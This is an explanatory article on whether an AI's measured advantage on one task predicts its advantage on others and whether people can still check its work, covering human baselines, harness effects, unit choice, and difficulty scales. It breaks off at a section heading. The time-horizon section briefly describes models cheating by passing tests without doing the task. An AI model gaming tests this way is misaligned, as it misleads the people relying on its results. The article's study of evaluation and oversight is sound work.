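# Whether an AI's advantage on one task predicts its advantage on others, and what people can still check

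## The three inferences from a measured advantage to human oversight

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some tasks better than people and others worse, and people can grade the systems' work on only some of these tasks. An AI's *advantage* on a task, or its performance gap, is how much better it does than a stated group of people under stated conditions. Companies, governments and researchers use measured advantages to predict where an AI will outperform people next and whether people will still be able to tell its good work from its bad. The study of these questions draws on the design of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the statistics of ability testing, and research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

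The clearest advantages come from contests with agreed marking. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system built for programming contests scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The best human score was 498.27. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu said that their models each scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), though a perfect score can only tie with the best contestants. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

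Suppose the head of a biology laboratory has a model with scores like these, and it proposes a series of experiments that would occupy her staff for four months. There is less evidence from laboratory work than from contests, and it is less favourable to the model. DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in the laboratory, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.7% of the available points on BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ligo drew from real experiments. In one task the model told two patterns of bands on a gel apart but matched them to the wrong identities, and so picked the wrong bacterial colony. OpenAI cautioned that higher scores did not make the model's laboratory judgement reliable. The laboratory head also cannot check the four-month plan the way these tasks were scored, because it has no reference answers.

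### Three inferences

If she reasons from the contest scores to the plan, she relies on one or more of these inferences, which are easy to run together:

- The *ranking inference*: a model that is stronger than other models at task A is also stronger than them at task B.
- The *advantage inference*: an AI that beats people at task A also beats them at task B.
- The *checking inference*: an AI that beats people at doing task B produces work at B that people cannot check.

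A model that leads others at one task may not lead them at another, so a single lead does not establish the ranking inference. In AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), seven models ran 4,079 real experiments through automated laboratories, and Google's Gemini scored highest for optimising recipes. DeepTech reported that when the testers introduced a hidden error into the liquid-handling equipment, 12 of the 20 affected runs got back to the target, but none of Gemini's three did. Three runs are too few to rank a model on, but no model led on all four of the skills tested. Measuring how common such reversals are requires statistics from many tasks, and a single dimension of ability, the general factor, may account for much of the pattern.

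Even if the ranking inference holds, a model that beats human experts at one task may trail them at another, because its rank among models doesn't determine how well humans perform. In an invented example, model X scores 90 at task A and 50 at task B, model Y scores 70 and 30, and human experts score 80 and 85. X leads Y by 20 points on both tasks, but it leads the experts by 10 points at A and trails them by 35 at B.

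Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 shows a contrast of this kind within AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and human experts design machine-learning experiments for a fixed problem, while a separate AI agent wrote the code, and compared how much computing each needed to reach the same score. Opus 4.8 was roughly level with the best expert attempt, at 0.84 times its efficiency (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78). A later model, Opus 5.5, reached 2.3. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits per paper, and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

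This is not a clean experiment, because the two studies used different software around the model and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. But the difference in how the tasks were scored probably matters. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a program could score, typically in under ten minutes, and the models saw a score as they worked. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of another model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

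The checking inference fails for a different reason, which is that a producer's advantage does not determine how hard its work is to check. A locksmith can open in two minutes a door that its owner could not open in a day, and the owner sees at once that it is open. Similarly, Ginsburg's contest system outscored every contestant, and the organisers could still mark its programs in the usual way. Work can also be hard to check when its producer has no advantage. Someone who missed a meeting cannot check a colleague's report of what was decided, although she would have remembered it just as well if she had been there. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues collected were worse than the experts' own, but in-depth grading still took experts days, so the study covered only two papers.

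*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, assumes that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and that the difficulty grows with the gap. This is a prudent assumption for planning, but it concerns capability in general. On a particular task, a system may far outperform its overseer and its work may still be as easy to check as before, as in the example of the jammed door.

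### What the terms cover

The *human baseline* is the measured performance of the people the AI is compared with, and changing those people can turn an advantage into a deficit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best of at least two expert attempts on each task. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents, the two participants per task could use a coding assistant that ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agent they were compared with, so the baseline is people working with AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*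 (2026) concludes that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and on the people sampled. Test conditions matter as much as the choice of people. In AISLE, GPT 5.5 scored 90.74 at optimising recipes in a simulator and 16.46 on real equipment.

*Doing* a task means producing an answer, and *checking* means judging whether a given answer is right; the research literature calls them generation and verification. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives the example of eigenvectors, the non-zero vectors that a matrix only rescales. A student who could not find one can still check a proposed vector *v* by substituting it into the equation *Av* = *λv* and seeing whether the two sides match. Research-level arguments have no such test, so checking one takes as much competence as producing it. Sometimes an AI can supply a certificate, which is extra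 material that makes its answer easy to check. Checking is not always easier than doing, however, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work by West and colleagues on cases where models seem to generate better than they verify.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of the AI and of the person checking it. An answer key usually stands in for it, and keys contain mistakes. An OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, a report on AI in physics. Some of its answers differed from the experts' solutions, and when the researchers rechecked their own steps, they found small errors in some of them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a demanding standard for a checker: its acceptances track ground truth, checking takes far less effort than producing an answer, and a system trained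 to get its answers accepted cannot make it accept false ones. According to the paper, such checkers exist only where formal rules determine whether an answer is correct, as in machine-checked proofs, running programs and games.

A *fuzzy task* is one without an agreed, quick test of success. Designing experiments is a fuzzy task. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* quotes a description of it as a "hard-hard problem", hard to solve and hard to verify. The project it covers connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks's robotic laboratory. The team chose a protein that glows green, so that each design gave a fast, unambiguous signal. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the system had cut the cost of making protein by about 40% against the best earlier figure, according to DeepTech. This is real evidence of skill at experimental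 design, but on a problem that people had first made easy to grade.

Expert opinion of a plan is a weak substitute for running it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas, some from human experts and some from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on one idea. Before execution, reviewers scored the AI's ideas higher overall, at 5.38 out of ten against 4.60 for the experts' ideas. After execution, the AI's ideas scored 3.41 and the experts' 3.97. The sample was too small to confirm this last difference, but the larger drop in the AI's scores was statistically significant.

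Robots make it easier to do the remaining check, which is to run the experiment. The business outlet Inc. Russia reported on a chemistry project by Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one in which AI systems planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes and an automated laboratory ran them. Most of the reactions failed at first. Chemists found that some of the starting materials were incompatible and helped correct the conditions, and the project ended with 52 compounds.

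*Oversight* means people judging an AI's work, with or without AI help, and acting on that judgement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, treats the human reviewer as another check that must be shown to be reliable. The same applies to AI help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and used GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine, to judge the resulting papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions of the scientists who had set the problems. On questions of scientific quality, human scientists agreed with the judge in about two-thirds of cases, Inc. Russia reported.

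### From single-task programs to general models

People have long observed that machines' abilities are uneven. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, while it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The usual explanation for this, now called Moravec's paradox, is that seeing and walking feel effortless to people because they have millions of years of evolution behind them, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes conscious effort. So how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how well a machine will do it.

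For a long time the programs that beat people each did one thing. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) cites as landmarks the Go program that Silver, Huang and colleagues described in 2016 and the program with which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a scientific example. Shah and colleagues credit it with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. The advantage inference rarely arises with programs like these. A Go program can't answer a question about proteins, and the rules of Go determine who won.

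Language models have improved at many tasks together. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra leads in fields including software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, so a buyer who has seen its mathematics scores has some reason to wonder about its other abilities. This breadth also changes oversight. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that people can oversee a single-task tool because it returns a score of known accuracy and they only have to decide whether that score makes sense in context. A general system automates the analysis itself, so proper oversight takes the time and expertise that its users hoped to save.

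Some cases fit the argument. According to Sky News Arabia, one researcher had ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and draft a paper together; the draft took hours, and people took weeks to check it. But the argument is too broad if it is applied to everything a general system produces, since an eigenvector, for example, is equally easy to check whichever system supplied it.

### The order of the judgement

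The laboratory head can start by measuring the gap between the model and people whose skill she can describe, on one task that has ground truth. She also needs a scale of difficulty, since a lead on easy questions may disappear on hard ones. With results from many tasks, she can test the ranking inference and the advantage inference separately. She needs those tests before she has grounds for a prediction about experimental design, where she has no measurements. She then has to find out whether a person could check an experimental plan at all, and how many bad plans actual reviewers let through. Next year's model will probably be stronger, so she has to estimate how that error rate changes as the gap widens. If her staff can test a plan easily and reliably, she can stop early and accept a plan that passes without knowing whether the model is better than they are at designing experiments.

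## Measure the gap between people and the AI on one task

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the best model in a comparison from August 2026 answered 94.6% correctly. The size of its lead over people depends on which people it is compared with. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has collected human scores from the literature. Experts who held or were studying for a PhD in the subject of the question scored 81.2%. Skilled people with the same level of training in other subjects scored 21.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The model leads the first group by about 13 percentage points and the second by about 73.

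### Choose the people

The lab sorts human baselines into average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts and top performers, and it treats committees separately. These labels are loose. OpenAI recruited a second group of PhD-level experts, who scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 11.5 points below the first group. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the "skilled generalist" is one computer science student who scored 40%, and the "top performer" is one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who scored 90%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the expert score of 89.8% is an estimate by the test's creators.

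A committee score can come from a majority vote or from combining everything that members got right separately. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles from 2019, crowd workers averaged 77%, while a panel that got credit whenever at least two members had solved some part of a puzzle scored 98%. The committee score of 35% on FrontierMath also combines the successes of several teams, which together included about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists. The teams had four and a half hours and internet access. These combined scores overstate what the group could achieve together, because a real committee has to recognise which member's answer is right.

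Taking the best of several attempts also raises the baseline. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two attempts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Testing more people therefore raises the score the AI has to beat, even if those people are no more skilled. In *AppSci-Bench*, the AI agent trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks and was level with or behind both on three. On the other tasks where it trailed the stronger attempt, it beat the weaker one, so whether it has an advantage depends on which person it is compared with.

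The laboratory head should compare the AI with whoever would otherwise do the work, so she should test her own staff. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing a representative sample of adults, which would suit a claim about people in general. But most adults know little molecular biology, so almost any model would look excellent at it by comparison.

### Match the conditions

People do worse when they are hurried, badly paid or unprepared, which widens the AI's lead even though the AI has not changed. Jaffe and Sherburn took unusual care to avoid this. They paid 24 researchers to read up on the field of their problem for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them the same computing budget, clock time and coding agent as the models. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

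*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew its baseline from 424 paid online workers, who took an average of 53 minutes to answer 18 questions, or about three minutes per question. They could use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. A model's lead is therefore measured against people who were hurried and had some AI help. Hurrying probably lowered their scores and the help probably raised them, so the baseline could be too low or too high.

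A single paper can mix several kinds of human baseline. *VISTA* (2026) tests a visual reasoning system on three benchmarks. It compares the system with members of the public who finished a game level, the median of 106 online players, and the average of 16 people with university degrees.

Several groups have written standards for human baselines, mostly about what to disclose. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, awards 10 points for stating a human score and 15 for also explaining how the researchers got it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks AI developers to describe whom they recruited, how they drew out people's performance, and how the human test differed from the AI's. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to name the population they compare with, since psychology relies heavily on educated people in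 rich Western countries. Researchers could follow all this advice and still have a poor baseline, as long as they described it honestly. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who judged that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support comparisons between people and AI.

### Fix what the AI may use

An AI's score also depends on its *harness*, the software around the model that controls its tools and what it remembers from one step to the next. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, chooses an action, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, scores each completed level by comparing the number of actions the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

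level score = (*h* / *a*)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Levels the AI does not finish score zero, and later levels count for more. A cap keeps one level finished in very few actions from dominating the result. A total of 60% does not mean that the AI solved 60% of the games.

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same set of private games. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Each score is the best from six settings of reasoning effort, but the settings don't explain the difference, because the model still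 scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when reasoning effort was set to "none".

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own product, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

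Which score to use depends on the comparison. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for ranking models because it gives every company's model the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. There is a good case for the Provider Adapter when comparing models with people, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A buyer should use the score from the harness she will run.

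A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the test. In *ARC-AGI-3*, one handcrafted harness raised the model Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The 97.1% score therefore partly reflects what the designers knew about the game.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, describes tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game and received a $5 bonus for each one they solved. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of about ten players finished each one. On the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The baseline *h* is the median for players who finished the level, so it excludes those who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

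Under the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describing this as effectively human parity. People were still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### Choose a unit

The size of a gap depends on how it is calculated, even when the people and the conditions are settled. The table compares experts with the best model on GPQA Diamond and on the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which tests knowledge that could help someone make such weapons. The scores come from a data set that researchers compiled to rate people and AIs on four separate skills.

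| Test | Experts | Best model | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of error rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 94.6% | 13.4 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| WMDP Biology | 60.5% | 87.5% | 27.0 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| WMDP Chemistry | 43.3% | 80.9% | 37.6 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

If people answer a share *h* of the questions correctly and the model a share *m*, the three units are:

- gap in points = *m* − *h*
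- ratio of error rates = (1 − *h*) / (1 − *m*)
- odds ratio = [*m* / (1 − *m*)] / [*h* / (1 − *h*)]

In percentage points the model's lead is smallest on GPQA Diamond, and by error rates it is largest there.

Percentage points are a good measure when the amount of work is fixed and every mistake does about the same harm. On 1,000 questions like those in each test, the model would give 134 more correct answers than the experts on GPQA and 376 more on WMDP Chemistry. The ratio of error rates is better when someone has to find and fix the remaining mistakes. On GPQA, the experts make 3.5 mistakes for each one the model makes.

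The odds ratio is harder to read, since 4.1 does not mean "four times as good", but it treats right and wrong answers symmetrically. Counting wrong answers instead of right ones only changes the ratio to its reciprocal. A ratio of success rates lacks this symmetry. It would put the model's largest lead in chemistry (1.9, against 1.2 on GPQA), which reverses the order that error rates give. Statistical models of ability usually use the logarithm of the odds, partly because of this symmetry.

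The choice of experts can matter as much as the unit. With the 69.7% group as the baseline, the gap on GPQA becomes 24.9 points, the ratio of error rates 5.6 and the odds ratio 7.6. GPQA then has the largest odds ratio of the three tests instead of the smallest.

Ratios as close as 3.5, 3.2 and 3.0 also can't be reliably ranked. On a test of 200 questions, a score near 94.6% means about 11 mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 19. The ratio of error rates could therefore be anywhere from about 2 to 6, even before accounting for uncertainty in the experts' score.

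### Correct for faults in the test

Multiple-choice tests have a floor, because someone who knows nothing still gets some answers right. If people and models guess at random among four options when they don't know the answer, the share they know is (score − 25%) / 75%. With this correction, the gap on WMDP Chemistry grows from 37.6 to 50.1 points and the odds ratio from 5.5 to 9.1. The ratio of error rates stays at 3.0, because the correction multiplies both error rates by the same amount. Floors can also make progress hard to see in the score. On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that cuts its actions from twenty times the human number to ten times gains less than one point.

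The human score limits how large a lead can be. No model can beat the GPQA experts by more than 18.8 points, and the best one already leads by 13.4. On WMDP Chemistry, a lead of up to 56.7 points was possible, which accounts for much of the larger gap there. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's older model o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, against 60% for experts. That is almost the same lead as in the table's biology row, so the test may be near its practical ceiling, or the newest models may not have taken it. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many tasks in such benchmarks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. An average over all the questions would make those gains look smaller.

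Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, inflates the AI's score. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the questions and gets 75% of the rest right, it scores 80%. People who score 78% appear to trail it, but they would lead by three points on new questions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an earlier ARC puzzle, used the benchmark's own numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, though it doesn't show how much that raised its score. ARC Prize now keeps 110 of its 135 games private and deliberately makes them unlike the public ones.

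Faulty answer keys usually inflate the stronger performer's error rate by a larger proportion. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 3% of the GPQA keys were wrong and that both the experts and the model gave the true answer to those questions. Their real error rates would be 15.8% and 2.4%, and the ratio between them would be 6.6 instead of 3.5, though the gap in percentage points would stay the same. If a model has learned the faulty keys from its training data, its score will instead be too high, because it gets credit for repeating the mistakes. The practical remedy is to recheck the questions on which strong performers disagree with the key, as the physicists did after OpenAI's model contradicted some of their solutions.

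### What a gap means without a natural unit

Correcting the test does not settle which of the three units is right, and there may be no right one. One degree Celsius is the same step in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a percentage point on a test has no such fixed relation to ability. Moving from 50% to 60% may take a little more knowledge and moving from 85% to 95% a great deal more, or the reverse, depending on the questions. Any stretching of the scale that keeps the scores in the same order fits the ranking equally well but changes the sizes of the gaps.

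More elaborate measures have the same problem. Item response theory estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together. Its ability scale looks even, but the spacing depends on the curve the statistician assumes to relate ability to the chance of a correct answer, and a different curve may fit the data equally well. The odds of winning are a natural unit for chess because being good at chess is close to being likely to win, but the odds of answering correctly are a less natural unit for biology, where skill is much less closely tied to answering questions. Time horizons are measured in minutes, but a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as skilled.

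Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. Physicists eventually resolved the disagreement by improving their theory and their measurements together. This gives some hope that measures of ability might improve in the same way, but there is no such theory for ability yet, and no fixed point like the boiling point of water to calibrate against.

Some conclusions hold in any unit. On one test under stated conditions, 94.6% is a better score than 81.2%. If next year's model scores higher and the test, people and conditions stay the same, its lead has grown. Comparing leads on different tests is much riskier. Even if a given percentage meant the same ability on both tests, one lead would be larger in every unit only if the range of scores it covers contained the other's, as 60% to 90% contains 70% to 80%. None of the leads in the table contains another,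 so we can't conclude from them that the model is further ahead of experts in chemistry than in biology.

The laboratory head can avoid much of the difficulty of measuring skill at biology by measuring the consequences of mistakes instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model picks the wrong bacterial colony in 5 of 100 trials, her staff pick the wrong one in 19, and each mistake wastes a working day. Using the model would then save 14 working days per 100 trials, and she can compare that saving with the model's price.

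## Choose a scale of task difficulty

The laboratory head now has an estimate of how much better the model is than her staff at picking bacterial colonies. To guess how it will do on harder tasks, she needs a way to rank tasks by difficulty. Researchers use at least five scales: how long a task takes a person, how hard people rate it, which AI models solve it, the combined cost of the people and AI that complete it, and the gap between human and AI results.

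A scale is useful for predicting what an AI will be able to do next if it passes four tests:

- *Measurable in advance*: people can place a task on the scale before any AI can do it.
- *Interpretable*: people can guess roughly where an unfamiliar task belongs.
- *Stable*: tasks keep their order as models improve, and models move along the scale at a steady rate.
- *Sufficient*: for someone who knows a task's place on the scale, other facts about the task add little to a prediction of whether an AI will succeed.

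None of the five scales passes all four.

| Scale | Measurable in advance | Interpretable | Stable | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Yes, but long tasks are expensive to time | Yes | Fairly | No |
| Human ratings | Yes, cheaply | Yes | Yes | No, often almost unrelated to models' success |
| Difficulty inferred from models' answers | No, some model must already have solved the task | Only after conversion to human time | Fairly | Nearly, for models like those that supplied the answers |
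| Combined human and AI cost | Roughly | Yes | No, because AI gets cheaper and better | Unknown |
| Gap between human and AI results | No | Yes | No | No |

### Human completion time

The best-known scale comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and published *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its data cover 170 tasks, which range from single steps at a computer to problems in AI research. Each has a human time, which is how long the task takes someone who knows the field but has not seen the task before. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of this time:

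chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × log₂(*H* / *t*)))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *β* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. On an eight-hour task it is 35%. The predicted chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model is reliable on four-hour tasks. It also doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, since it may finish in a few minutes.

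Human time is easy to interpret because people know roughly how long their own work takes. Progress along the scale has also been fairly regular. METR originally found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, but in its data from spring 2024 onwards the doubling time is closer to four months. Extrapolating the older rate would have underestimated the newer models.

The method becomes harder to use as tasks get longer, because few people will do a long software task without AI, and if they use AI, their time no longer measures unaided human work. METR's curve predicts results at least as well as the alternatives, but other reasonable curves give substantially different horizons. METR's tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. If AI systems do worse on fuzzy tasks that take people equally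 long, METR's horizons overstate their ability at work in general.

A model's horizon also depends on how the testers score cheating, such as passing the test without doing the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes ten attempts at four-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the testers discard those attempts. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon is then about 2.5, 10.6 or 5.6 hours, respectively. METR scores cheated attempts as zero. This makes sense for a buyer, who can't use a fake solution, but it may understate the model's skill, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had tried.

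The more serious problem is that tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI. One program may take six hours because it needs a lot of routine code, and another because it needs one good idea. The routine code will probably be much easier for a language model. Laboratory work also includes waiting, such as an overnight incubation that takes twelve hours and no skill. The laboratory head must also decide which work to time. Her staff would need four months to carry out the plan, but the model only has to design it, which might take one of her scientists two weeks.

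### Difficulty inferred from models' answers

Researchers can also estimate difficulty without timing anyone, by looking at which models solve which tasks. For this they use item response theory, with models as the test-takers. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. The other parameter, *a*, is the task's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A model whose ability is one unit above a task's difficulty solves the task 73% of the time if *a* is 1, and 95% of the time if *a* is 3. If *a* is 0, strong and weak models do equally well and the task reveals nothing about ability.

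This is better than counting failures, because it accounts for which models failed. If only weak models have tried a task, most may fail even though the task is fairly easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar method to whole benchmarks.

The units have no meaning on their own. If a statistician added 10 to every ability and every difficulty, all the predictions would stay the same. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, made the units meaningful by linking them to human time. They fitted the two-parameter model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then compared the inferred difficulty of METR's tasks with METR's human times. The relation was close to a straight line:

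log(human time) = slope × *b* + intercept

Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26, so a doubling of human time corresponds to about 0.85 units of difficulty. The fitted line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

Liu and colleagues then used the line to estimate human times for other benchmarks. People have sorted the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the median estimate rose with each band. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking contests, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the time the first human solvers took. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from descriptions of the tasks, were less accurate on both benchmarks. When four leading models estimated times for 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, their estimates for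 the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

On Cybench, however, R² was only 0.45. The figure is probably higher on METR's tasks because they cover a much wider range of lengths, from single steps to research problems. Predicting that a research problem will take longer than a single step is easier than putting ten research problems in order. If the tasks had half the spread in difficulty and the same scatter around the line, an R² of 0.81 would fall to about 0.52. Predictions are therefore likely to be much less accurate among tasks of similar length than across METR's full range.

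A model's ability on the converted scale is also its time horizon, since a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. The best models in the data, from late 2025, had a horizon of roughly two hours, and the horizon had doubled about every six months. This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, because Liu and colleagues used METR's human times to set the scale and METR's test results to help estimate the models' abilities. They describe the support as independent.

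Forecasters most want to place the tasks that no model has solved, but these can't be placed reliably on this scale, because the data show only that they are too hard for the models tested so far. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of their Cybench analysis for this reason.

The inferred times also can't show where AI is better or worse than people. Suppose models usually fail a task that a person finishes in ten minutes. Because models fail it, the method will rate the task as difficult and estimate a human time of several hours. The task will then look like an ordinary long one, and the data won't show the human advantage. To find an advantage, researchers need to measure human times separately.

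### Human ratings

Asking an expert how hard a question is takes much less work than timing people as they answer it, but expert ratings are often poor predictors of which questions models get wrong. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of models' answers to six sets of questions from a public leaderboard. It estimated each question's difficulty with the Rasch model, a simpler form of item response theory which assumes that every question separates stronger models from weaker ones equally well. It then compared these estimates with human indicators of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of the answer.

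Most of the rank correlations were weak. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) The strongest was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for models on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on MATH. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, longer answers went with slightly easier questions. So an indicator that works for one test can fail on another, even within mathematics.

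#### Training on one level of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues also tested whether training on questions of one difficulty helps models answer questions of another. Developers would like training on easy questions to be enough, because people can mark easy questions more reliably. Hase and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

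The researchers sorted each set of questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest for models. They trained seven open models from the Qwen and Llama families on one group at a time, tested them on the other nine, and compared the results with their scores from before this training. The training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large enough, models often did worse than before the training.

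On MMLU-Pro, for example, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. Training on the hardest groups of BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, made the model worse at the easy questions. But on ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, training on one group made almost no difference to the others. On GSM8K, the benefits carried over moderately well for the Qwen models but mostly not for the Llama models.

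Two differences may explain why these results are less encouraging than the earlier ones. Hase and colleagues relied partly on human judgements of difficulty, so their "hard" questions may have included many that models find easy. They also compared fewer levels, which makes the distances smaller. The largest model in the new study had only 14 billion parameters, and the researchers used a single training method, in which models learn to imitate given answers. The results therefore don't show that a much larger model, or one that learns by trial and error, would have the same difficulty.

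The study gives some evidence that inferred difficulty is stable. Newer Qwen models, which were not used to estimate the difficulties, also scored steadily lower from the easiest group to the hardest.

### How far people and models find the same tasks hard

School grades and answer lengths are only stand-ins for human difficulty. Three studies compared models' results with what people actually got right and found moderate agreement.

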